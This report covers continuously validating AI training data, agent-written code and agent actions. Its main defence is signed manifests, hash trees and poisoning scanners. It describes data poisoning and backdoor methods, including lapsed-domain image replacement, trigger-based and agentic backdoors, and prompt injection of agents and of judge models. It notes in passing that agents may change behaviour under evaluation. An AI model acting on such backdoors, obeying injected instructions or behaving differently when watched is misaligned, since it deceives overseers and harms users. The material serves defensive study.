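# Continuous validation of training data, agent-written code and agent actions in AI systems

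## What is checked, and what makes the checking continuous

Continuous validation of an AI system means repeating defined checks for as long as people train and use it, instead of testing it once before release. The checks cover the system's training data, the code it writes, and the actions it takes on other systems. Separate groups of engineers already run each kind of check, but there seems to be no standard that covers all three under this name. *From hype to control*, a web page by the consultancy Deloitte, uses "continuous validation" for agents alone. *Continuous RAI Validator*, a responsible AI (RAI) design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, covers the outcomes of AI components while they run. Treating the three as one practice is therefore a proposal, and the main reason to take it seriously is that a fault in the training data can lead to a faulty action.

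### How a fault travels

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model is good at predicting the text in a collection of examples, each of which is called a record. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on a narrower collection, and can turn a general model into one that writes code in a firm's own style. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, warns that models get their decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

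An agent is a language model that works in steps and acts on other systems through tools. The model only produces text, which can include tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as one that reads a file or sends a message. The software around the model, called the harness, finds each tool call, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. An execution path is the whole sequence of model outputs, tool calls, processes, and file or network operations through which a decision takes effect. A trace is the stored record of that path.

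In a hypothetical case, an attacker posts a few hundred programming answers on public websites. Each answer solves a real problem but builds a database query by pasting the user's text straight into the command. This flaw allows SQL injection, where a visitor can change what the command does by typing a fragment of database language in place of a name. The answers end up in a fine-tuning set. This is data poisoning, which means adding records to training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

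Some weeks later, a coding agent built on the fine-tuned model writes an order-lookup function for the customer-service department. The function pastes its input into the database query, as the poisoned answers did. It passes its tests because they use ordinary order numbers, and it goes live as a tool for a second agent, which answers customers' mail. One customer's message contains a fragment of database language where the order number should be. The second agent copies the fragment into a tool call, the function runs, and the database returns every customer's orders.

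The same fault has appeared as bad advice in a training record, one line in a source file, and a query that returned forty thousand rows instead of one. A data scan would have to find the advice in a huge collection of mostly harmless text. Checking the code is much easier, because the pattern is old and the file is short. A check on the running system can detect the fault without identifying its cause, but only as the orders leave the database. There is therefore a case for running all three checks, but not for giving them equal resources. For this flaw, the code check is probably the best use of resources. It is less useful against a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input (the trigger) is present. An agent with a backdoor may write clean code for months, leaving nothing for a code check to find.

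Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, survey how weaknesses pass between the layers of web systems built on language models. They argue that most earlier surveys treated the model as the end point of an attack, when it often passes the attack on to other parts of the system. The survey classifies these routes, so it supports the claim that faults travel between layers but does not establish how often they do.

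An agent's execution path can be unsafe even when the data and code are clean. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden text causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

### Unaltered is not the same as fit for use

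Integrity and validity are separate properties, though people often confuse them. An object has integrity if nobody has altered it since someone vouched for it, and validity if it is fit for its purpose.

Integrity checks rely mainly on two tools, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to build a second file that gives the same string. A digital signature ties the hash to a signer, who computes the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since.

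Neither tool measures quality. If the firm in the example hashes and signs the poisoned answers on the day they arrive, they will pass every later integrity check because nobody has changed them. The flawed function can also have a valid signature. Actions have the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with far too much access. An attacker uses its privileges through a compromised tool, and the payments go out under the agent's real identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. A usable record can also fail the integrity check, for example if someone corrects a spelling error without signing the change.

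Official terminology blurs this distinction somewhat. The NSA guidance uses the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which covers provenance (documented origin and history), lineage, conformance with business rules and, lastly, the absence of unexpected change in data in transit. In this report, "integrity" means only the absence of unexpected change.

### Measuring a check that makes mistakes

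A hash comparison almost never errs. Validity checks err all the time, and three ratios describe how. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of all items that are harmful, then

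precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The term p matters more than people tend to expect. This example and the ones below use an invented firm that each week adds 1,000,000 training records, merges 2,000 agent-written changes into its shared code, and logs 7,000,000 tool calls. Suppose 100 of the new records are poisoned and 200 of the code changes have a flaw. The firm has one check for records and another for code changes, each with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

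| | Training records | Agent-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Items per week | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful items (assumed) | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful items flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless items flagged | 9,999 | 18 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 91% |

The two checks do equally well on the first two ratios, but a flagged code change nearly always contains a flaw, while only about one in 112 flagged records is poisoned. A supplier who quotes only those two ratios leaves out the share of flags that are correct, which determines whether anyone will keep reading the alarms.

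A firm can measure a check's precision from ordinary work, since people examine what the check flags. Nobody examines what it lets through, so to estimate the detection rate the firm has to plant known faults or label a sample by hand. That estimate holds only for faults similar to the ones planted or found in the sample.

### Three meanings of "continuous"

The oldest form of continuous checking is continuous integration, in which programmers merge their work into the shared code often and every merge starts an automatic build and a run of tests. Machine-learning teams applied the same practice to data. A program compares each arriving batch with a written description of the fields, types and ranges it should contain, and stops the batch if it doesn't match. In this first sense, "continuous" means at every change. The NSA and its partners ask for verification each time new data or user feedback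 enters a model, cleaning of the data before every training or fine-tuning run, and a check of the database's certificate when a training run opens it. If the certificate check fails, they want the team to abort the run and audit the database.

The second sense of continuous is checking on a schedule, which can catch problems that arise without any change to the dataset or code. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses. If a domain lapses and someone else buys it, the content at an address can change while the list stays the same. The guidance therefore asks curators to download the material again periodically and compare it with the original. Similarly, a library that seemed sound in March can turn out to be vulnerable in June even if nobody has edited the code. The agencies let the interval depend on the system and its use rather than setting a general one, with closer monitoring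 in high-stakes fields such as healthcare.

In the third sense, checking is continuous because it happens while the system is operating. This approach derives from runtime verification, a branch of computer science in which a monitor compares the events of a running program with a formal statement of what the program may do. Agents need this monitoring more than ordinary software does, because passing a check before release is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, and agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation.

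If a system decides an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker who arrives later can exploit the outdated approval. The agencies recommend making a new decision for each request. For the invented firm, that could mean up to seven million decisions a week, compared with 2,000 for its code changes, so the decisions have to be fast and mostly automatic.

CSIRO's pattern sits between the second sense and the third. While the system runs, a validator compares outcomes, such as the route that a navigation system recommends, with stated requirements. Its operators choose when and how often it does this. When an outcome meets a predefined condition, the validator sends an alert to rebuild the component. CSIRO lists one drawback, a serious one: the method works badly for risks that are hard to quantify. For example, it is much harder to write a rule that checks whether a reply to a customer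 was fair than one that counts the rows a query returns.

### What governments ask for

Official guidance already recommends many of these checks, but across several documents. The main text on training data is still the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to record where data came from in a signed ledger that allows only additions, to verify hashes, to have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision, and to consider demanding formal certification from suppliers. This advice on integrity is definite, but their advice on validity is much less so. They call filtering malicious material out of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing precise methods is impractical for now.

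They do offer the rule of thumb that, for systems in operation, gradual changes in performance suggest natural drift in the input data, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule can fail, because a backdoor may not affect ordinary performance until its trigger appears, and an attacker can poison the data gradually.

The fullest text on agents is the May 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend evaluating agents continuously throughout development, monitoring all of an agent's operations and not just its inputs and outputs, and requiring human approval before high-impact actions. However, they also write that gaps in today's evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This explains why they advise using agents only for low-risk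 and non-sensitive tasks, which limits the damage an agent can do when nobody can establish that it is safe. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations back to this guidance and mentioned live monitoring, alerts, logs and a means of halting agents.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean "AI", as a September 2026 executive order requires of federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. It says that organisations should validate the monitors themselves, and should verify containment before they let agents resume work after an incident.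 The earlier texts treat both points more lightly.

Their central term, "control incident", covers only actions that nobody instructed. A footnote counts actions that result from prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so such attacks do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The co-founder of a security company calls this a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He also objects that the document's monitoring layers (model, harness, host and network) omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point about accounts is sound, and NIST has partly addressed it elsewhere. Biometric Update reports that design principles NIST published on 27 October treat every agent as a separate identity and call for a tamper-evident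 record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet these principles.

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA's newest guidance recommends tighter access controls and advance authorization to counter AI-driven attacks on government and critical infrastructure. The guidance mainly addresses AI used by attackers rather than the agents a firm runs for itself.

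Agent-written code gets the least attention. Neither the 2025 data guidance nor the May 2026 agent guidance has a section on it, though an appendix to the agent guidance refers readers to general frameworks for secure software development. A firm that followed only the main recommendations in the two documents would have detailed instructions for the poisoned answers and for the tool call that leaked the orders, but few for the function in between, where the flaw was easiest to catch.

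## Checking where training data came from and whether it has changed

The flaw in that function began as poisoned answers in a training set, so the data is the earliest place to look for it. Before a firm can judge the quality of its records, it has to know which records it holds, where each came from and whether anyone has changed them since. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposed such checks as an alternative to statistical detectors of poisoning, which make more mistakes.

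### From snapshot to training run

The invented firm can start by copying each week's million records into storage that nobody can overwrite. If it checked a live folder instead, someone could change a file between the check and the training run. The snapshot also gives the firm something to compare later copies with. *Trainwreck* (2023) describes an attack on image classifiers that subtly changes their training images. It lists a guaranteed-clean reference copy first among its defences, because the attack does most harm when it alters the only copy.

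Next, a program computes a hash of each record. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a proposal for audio data, hashes each sample's identifier and label together with its files, so changing either the label or the recording changes the hash. *Trainwreck* recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 over MD5, an older function for which people can build two different files with the same hash. With MD5, a dishonest supplier could deliver a harmless file and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash.

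The program then writes a manifest, a list with one line per record giving its identifier, source, collection date, licence and hash. Someone authorised to approve the data signs the manifest, so a single signature covers all million records. The signing key should not be on the machines that collect the data, because an intruder there could then alter a record, rewrite its line and sign the manifest again. The firm can also post a hash of each manifest to a log that allows only additions, which makes it hard even for the key's owner to replace an old version without being noticed.

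Before every training run, the training program checks the signature, hashes the records again and stops if anything differs. In the *Poisoned Acoustics* design, each earlier stage of the pipeline also signs its output, so data changed between two stages no longer matches its signature.

Finally, the firm writes a lineage record for the new model, listing the manifest's hash, the starting model, the training code version and the settings. If an alarm goes off months later, investigators can use this record to identify which data to examine.

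A lineage record is still only a claim by whoever ran the training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) links such records in a chain of hashes, which protects them from alteration but, as the paper acknowledges, does not prove that the training was computed correctly. *OVIG* (2026) fixes the starting model, the dataset and the training rules in advance, so that a committee can replay the training and compare the results. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), cryptographic proofs of training require a lot of computation and some work only for tiny models, while statistical methods can usually show that a data record was used but not that it was left out. The paper proposes a check based on random sampling that needs less computation and is meant to show both. For now, most firms would probably gain more from having the training program write the lineage record automatically than from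 these methods.

### Finding one changed record

A flat list of a million SHA-256 hashes takes up about 32 megabytes, and anyone who wants to check one record against a signature on the list needs the whole list. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes that need. The program joins the record hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash, the root, remains, and the firm signs only the root.

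Suppose a dataset has eight records and someone has altered the sixth in the firm's working copy. The table compares the signed tree with a tree built from that copy, using invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Records covered | Signed tree | Working copy | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 (root) | 7c1e | 09ba | no |
| 1–4 | d240 | d240 | yes |
| 5–8 | 51f7 | e3c8 | no |
| 5–6 | a90b | 2d74 | no |
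| 7–8 | 6ef2 | 6ef2 | yes |
| 5 | 38cd | 38cd | yes |
| 6 | b415 | f08a | no |

The hashes for records 1–4 match, so the firm can skip that half of the tree. It finds the altered record, record 6, after seven comparisons. With a million records, the tree has twenty levels below the root, so finding one altered record takes at most 41 comparisons.

This saves work only if the firm already has a tree for the working copy. Storage software can keep one up to date with little computation, since changing a record changes only that record's hash and the twenty above it. However, if an intruder edits the disk directly, the stored tree will no longer match the data. The firm therefore still has to hash every record at some point, and the obvious time is when the training program reads it.

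An outside auditor can also check a single record without receiving the rest, using only that record, the signed root and the twenty neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. Spot checks like this are fairly good at detecting large-scale tampering. If someone has altered 100 of the million records, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten records were altered, the chance falls to about 26%.

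### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

These checks assume that the firm holds the data, but publishers release many of the largest image collections as lists of web addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. *DataComp* (2023), for example, released its CommonPool collection as 12.8 billion web addresses with accompanying text. As *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out, anyone who wants the dataset has to scrape the web for it again. A signature on such a list does not cover the images they download.

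*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could have cheaply replaced some of the images in web-scale datasets by buying the lapsed domains that had hosted them. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some of the domains had already lapsed.

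To see whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and answered them only with "not found" errors. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen image the label they wanted. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an actual attack and found none.

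They propose that the publisher supply a SHA-256 hash of every image and that the download program discard any image that does not match. Six datasets had adopted this by the paper's later revision: Google's Conceptual Captions sets CC3M and CC12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool also has SHA-256 hashes, labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". In 2024, LAION, a non-profit publisher of datasets, released a cleaned version of LAION-5B that also lists a hash for each image, according to heise's *RE-LAION-5B*. MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC all appeared after the first version of the paper but had no hashes.

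Publishing hashes helps only if downloaders check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. The team added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most widely used download program, but it is unclear how many people turn it on. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) used img2dataset to collect CommonPool images and, by early April 2026, had tried 372 million addresses. About 2.9% failed because the domain name no longer existed, which could let an attacker buy the name, although not all of those names would be for sale. The paper does not list hash mismatches among the main causes of failure. Web images change so often that a hash check would have produced many mismatches, so the crawler probably did not use one.

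Users have an understandable reason to leave the hash check off, because it can discard most of their usable data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had re-encoded, resized or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. The check correctly detected these changes, but as a test for poisoning it would have had a false positive rate of about 62%, assuming that practically all of the changes were harmless.

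Perceptual hashes would save much of this data because they stay the same when an image changes only slightly. However, they do not offer real protection, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the expected hash.

A better solution, where the law allows it, is for the publisher to host copies of the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a set of 12.4 million images whose maintainers can do this because they understand the images to be in the public domain. When they replace a problematic image, they record the decision in a changelog for that item. Hosting copies also keeps images available when the original links or identifiers stop working. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) reports that of 8,846 Google Street View identifiers published as a dataset in January 2024, only 4,526 still worked in August 2026.

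### Attestations and bills of materials

A manifest identifies the files in a dataset but contains little information about how they were made. For that the firm needs an attestation, a signed statement of who made something, how, and from what. The main formats come from ordinary software. In-toto defines signed statements about the steps of a production process, and SLSA sets graded requirements for how software is built and documented. A bill of materials is an inventory of components, and its two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe datasets and models.

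A complete inventory can still be inaccurate. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. The draft, which is not a standard, proposes a chain of signed attestations from the training data to each output. The objection is slightly too strong, since a publisher can include file hashes in a bill of materials and sign the whole document. But a signature cannot show that the publisher trained on the listed dataset, so the buyer still depends on the publisher's honesty and record-keeping.

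Model signing is further along. A model consists of many files, including its settings and the tokenizer that splits text into units. Changing any file the model needs can alter its behaviour, according to *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP. The guide's statement that no standard covers this is out of date. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a model-signing tool that supports several kinds of key with one hashing scheme and signature format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents the accompanying specification. Anyone who downloads a signed model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Hashing very large files can become a burden, and *Sentry* (2025) concentrates on that step.

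The evidence on adoption comes mostly from the companies and groups involved. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF reports that the specification has also been integrated into Google's Kaggle. Neither statement shows how many users verify the signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (March 2026) still listed further standardisation as future work. Dataset signing seems to be behind model signing. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk, presented applying the same signing method to datasets as an extension.

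### Data that keeps arriving

A weekly snapshot suits data that arrives in bulk, but user feedback and scraped updates may arrive all day. The firm can collect them into batches, close each batch at a fixed time, and sign its root together with the previous batch's root. Nobody can then remove or alter an old batch without breaking every later link. If a user asks for a record to be deleted, the firm can erase the content and keep the hash, so the tree still verifies. For short personal records, the firm should include a random value in each hash and erase it along with the content. Otherwise, someone could guess the content and check the guess against the hash.

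OWASP warns that when a model keeps learning from data collected in operation, part of its training set is in the live system and needs protection there. It recommends version control, restricted access and integrity checks for feedback datasets. The manifest for feedback should also record which account sent each rating and which model version it concerns. Developers can then remove all ratings from a suspicious account, although they can't use hashes to tell whether a rating was honest.

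Provenance records for model-written text need to include the name of the model that wrote it. The 2026 recaptioning project stored a hash of each machine-written image caption, a link to its source image and the name of the captioning model. If that model later turns out to be faulty, users can find every caption it produced.

Agents also read from document stores while they work. OWASP argues that these stores need the same controls as training data because they influence the model's behaviour in the same way. They may need faster controls, because an altered document can affect the next answer without first going through a training run that someone could stop. The firm should therefore check a document's hash when it enters the store and again when an agent retrieves it, and record the hash in the trace.

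Whether a scraped update contains malicious edits can depend on when the firm takes its snapshot. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which periodically publishes copies of its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do so preserves it permanently. The researchers used past edit records, without editing any articles themselves, to estimate that an attacker with good timing could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot if no other defences stopped them. Hashes would not have revealed the edits, because the snapshot would have accurately copied the vandalised pages.

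Bad data has to be caught before it is signed. The researchers suggested holding each snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A firm that scrapes programming forums could also wait before using new posts, but the delay helps only if someone notices the flaw in the meantime. The poisoned answers in the hypothetical case solve real problems, so readers might never complain, and the firm would have to examine the answers' content to find the flaw.

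## Scanning training data for poisoned records

A hash check can't distinguish a poisoned answer from a good one, so the firm also has to examine the contents of its records before anyone signs them. With a million new records a week, software has to do most of the reading. A scanner scores each record by how suspicious it looks, and the firm removes or reviews records that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more poison but also flags more harmless records. The scoring method determines what a scanner can find.

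### Rules, word counts and perplexity

The simplest scanner is a list of rules. It searches the text of each record for fixed patterns, such as a known trigger string or a command that downloads and runs a script, and reports any match. The invented firm could write a rule for programming answers that paste user input into a database query. The rule would flag most of the poisoned answers, along with every answer written in good faith that has the same flaw. Removing those too would do little harm, since they would teach the model the same flaw. But someone has to know the pattern in advance, and a change of wording often prevents a match.

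A word-frequency scanner doesn't need to know the pattern, but it does need a second dataset that the firm trusts. It counts each word in both datasets and divides:

ratio(w) = count of w in the new data / count of w in the trusted data.

If a word never occurs in the trusted data, the scanner uses 1 as the denominator. If the two datasets are the same size, an ordinary word such as "database" has a ratio close to 1, while a made-up trigger word that occurs 250 times, only in the new data, has a ratio of 250. The scanner flags the records that contain the words with the highest ratios. It can't detect poison that uses common words at normal rates, and it will flag harmless records that name a product released last month.

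*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on an older backdoor dataset in which an odd word marks the poisoned records. The filter removed all the poisoned records and no clean ones. It wrongly flagged 3.6% of records in a clean dataset, and it missed every harmful record in a dataset about Israeli dishes, even with the best possible trusted data for comparison.

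Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ).

If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. The scanner runs each record through a model trained on other data and flags the records with the highest perplexity. Random strings score very high, but so do rare languages, tables of figures and unusual code. Fluent poison scores low, and the poisoned answers in the hypothetical case would look like any other programming answer. Averaging over a long record can also hide a short trigger. The firm can score short passages separately, but this creates more chances for false alarms.

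### Outliers in representation space

As a model processes a record, its inner layers turn the text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a representation. Similar records get similar representations. If the poisoned records share a feature, such as a trigger, their representations may form a cluster separate from the rest.

A method called spectral signatures looks for such a group. It takes the representation rᵢ of each record and subtracts the mean μ of all of them. It then finds the top singular vector v of the centred data, which is the direction of length 1 along which the records differ most. The score of record i is its squared projection on that direction:

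sᵢ = ((rᵢ − μ) · v)².

Suppose ten records each have a two-number representation. Eight clean records lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and two poisoned records lie at (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0) and the records differ most along the horizontal axis, so v is (1, 0). The clean records score 0, 1 or 4, and the poisoned ones score 16.

The example works because a fifth of the records are poisoned. A group that makes up a small fraction ε of the data, at a distance D from the rest, adds only about εD² to the variance in its direction. If 250 records in a million are poisoned, ε is 0.00025, and the poisoned group would have to lie about 63 standard deviations away to add as much variance as the clean records have along their most variable direction. Otherwise v will probably reflect some ordinary difference, such as that between English and Spanish text, and the scanner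 will flag harmless records at the edge of that range.

The firm can improve its chances by scanning smaller groups of records, but only if the poisoned records are concentrated in some of those groups. For example, if all 250 poisoned records are among 5,000 answers about databases, they make up 5% of that group, and the required distance falls to about 4.6 standard deviations.

### Influence estimates

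Another approach is to ask which records taught the model a particular behaviour. Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts a text. The gradient of the loss shows how it would change if each number in the model increased slightly. When the model takes a training step of size η on record z, its loss on some other text t falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients, gz and gt. Adding this up over saved stages of training gives an estimate of the record's influence:

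influence(z, t) ≈ Σ η (gz · gt).

Given an example of bad behaviour, the records with the highest estimated influence on it are the most likely causes. Estimating influence requires a model that is at least partly trained and a gradient for every record. For a large model, each gradient contains billions of numbers unless the scanner compresses it. The example is harder to obtain, because a firm that doesn't know what the attacker wants has none to start from. Influence estimates are therefore more useful after an alarm, when investigators have a bad output and a lineage record that identifies the data to search. Even then, several hundred poisoned records may have a large combined effect but only a small influence individually.

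### A language model as judge

A language model can also read each record and judge it according to written instructions. Unlike a word count, it can respond to meaning. For example, it might notice that a programming answer solves the stated problem but is vulnerable to SQL injection.

In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the judge read 1,000 records to identify suspicious themes and then removed every record in the dataset that matched one. It caught all the poisoned records in the older backdoor dataset, with a false positive rate of 6%. Some of those false positives were objectionable records that lacked the trigger word. On the clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of records. At that rate, a judge that caught all 250 poisoned records in a dataset of a million would also flag about 78,000 clean ones, so only about one in 313 flagged records would be poisoned.

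Judges do much better when given details of the attack. With a full description, the judge found every record in the Israeli dishes dataset that the word counts had missed, with no false positives. In another test, a judge given the codebook for messages hidden in multiple-choice answers removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Few defenders will have such a codebook. A judge also reads untrusted text, so a record could contain a prompt injection instructing the judge to approve it. The firm should treat the judge's output as a score and give the judge no tools.

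### Judging records one at a time or together

Rules, perplexity filters and most language-model judges check each record separately. This makes them easy to run on data as it arrives, but they can miss poison made up of records that are harmless individually. For example, one programming answer that builds a query badly is normal on the public web. It is suspicious when several hundred such answers come from new accounts and all write the query in the same uncommon way, but only a scanner that compares records can detect this.

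In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a scanner for poisoned records in image-text data, which consists of pictures paired with captions or answers. They argue that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look plausible, but the pairs must still push the model towards the same behaviour. This should leave patterns across the dataset, which the scanner looks for before training begins.

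TraceGuard first uses CLIP, a public model that represents both images and text, to find the ten nearest neighbours of each pair by image and the ten nearest by text. One of its six measurements, called neighbour support, checks whether pairs with similar images also have similar text:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ (similarity of text i to text j), over the k pairs j whose images are closest to image i.

If a picture of a dog has the caption "a red sports car", its neighbours will be other dog pictures with captions about dogs, so its support will be low. The same calculation can also start from similar texts and compare their images. Other measurements include how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption more like those of similar pictures.

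The program ranks all pairs on these measurements, combines them into five rankings, and counts how many of the five place each pair in the top 10%. It then looks for a split between pairs with high counts and the rest, and refines the suspicious group using phrases that its members share. The program doesn't require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

The researchers tested TraceGuard on 19 combinations of attack and training task. The table gives the averages for TraceGuard and the three filters they compared it with.

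| Filter | What it examines | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between an image and its own text | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | A vision-language model's judgement of each pair | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Detect-CLIP | How densely other pairs surround each pair | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | Patterns across the dataset | 98.4% | 5.4% |

TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poison in every case. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the filtered data, although one of the attacks barely worked even without filtering. CLIPScore and VDC did well on some attacks but missed others almost completely, and Detect-CLIP never removed more than half of the poison. These results come from TraceGuard's developers, but the comparison supports judging the dataset as a whole.

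The same paper contains good evidence against relying on the average. In one case TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as with no filter. The pairs TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack. In a separate test of that attack, removing only the poison the filter had found left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

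Low poison rates are a more serious problem. TraceGuard missed the poison at all four non-zero rates tested below 5%. The invented firm's 250 records would make up 0.025% of a week's data. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could also evade it, though doing so sometimes weakened the attack. In one test, they reduced the share of poison it found to 1%, but their changes had already cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%. Against another attack, the filter found only 13% of the poison, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

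TraceGuard also removes data when there is no poison. It discarded 5–10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean mixture. A removal therefore doesn't show that an attack took place, and a firm that used the filter every week would lose some good data.

### How many poisoned records are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of the training data they make up, at least for the behaviours tested. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of data that the attacker controls. That made large models seem fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could place in it.

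They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models received more text, in line with common practice, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

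The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. 100 poisoned documents were too few to create it, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mostly determined whether the attack succeeded. They also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

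These behaviours are narrow. The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, and it is probably also easy to learn. Each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens, so a perplexity scanner would have had a good chance of finding them. Anthropic, which took part in the study, writes that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

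In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a prompt contained a trigger. When the trigger was text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

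A harmful action can survive clean training, but training it in seems to take far more poisoned data than training in gibberish output does. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the earlier result, the rare string triggered the action on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as much poison, it did so on 20% in a comparable run. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a run with an intermediate amount of poison gave 0.8%, so the low results are noisy. The study kept the total amount of text fixed, so we can't tell from it whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters for this behaviour.

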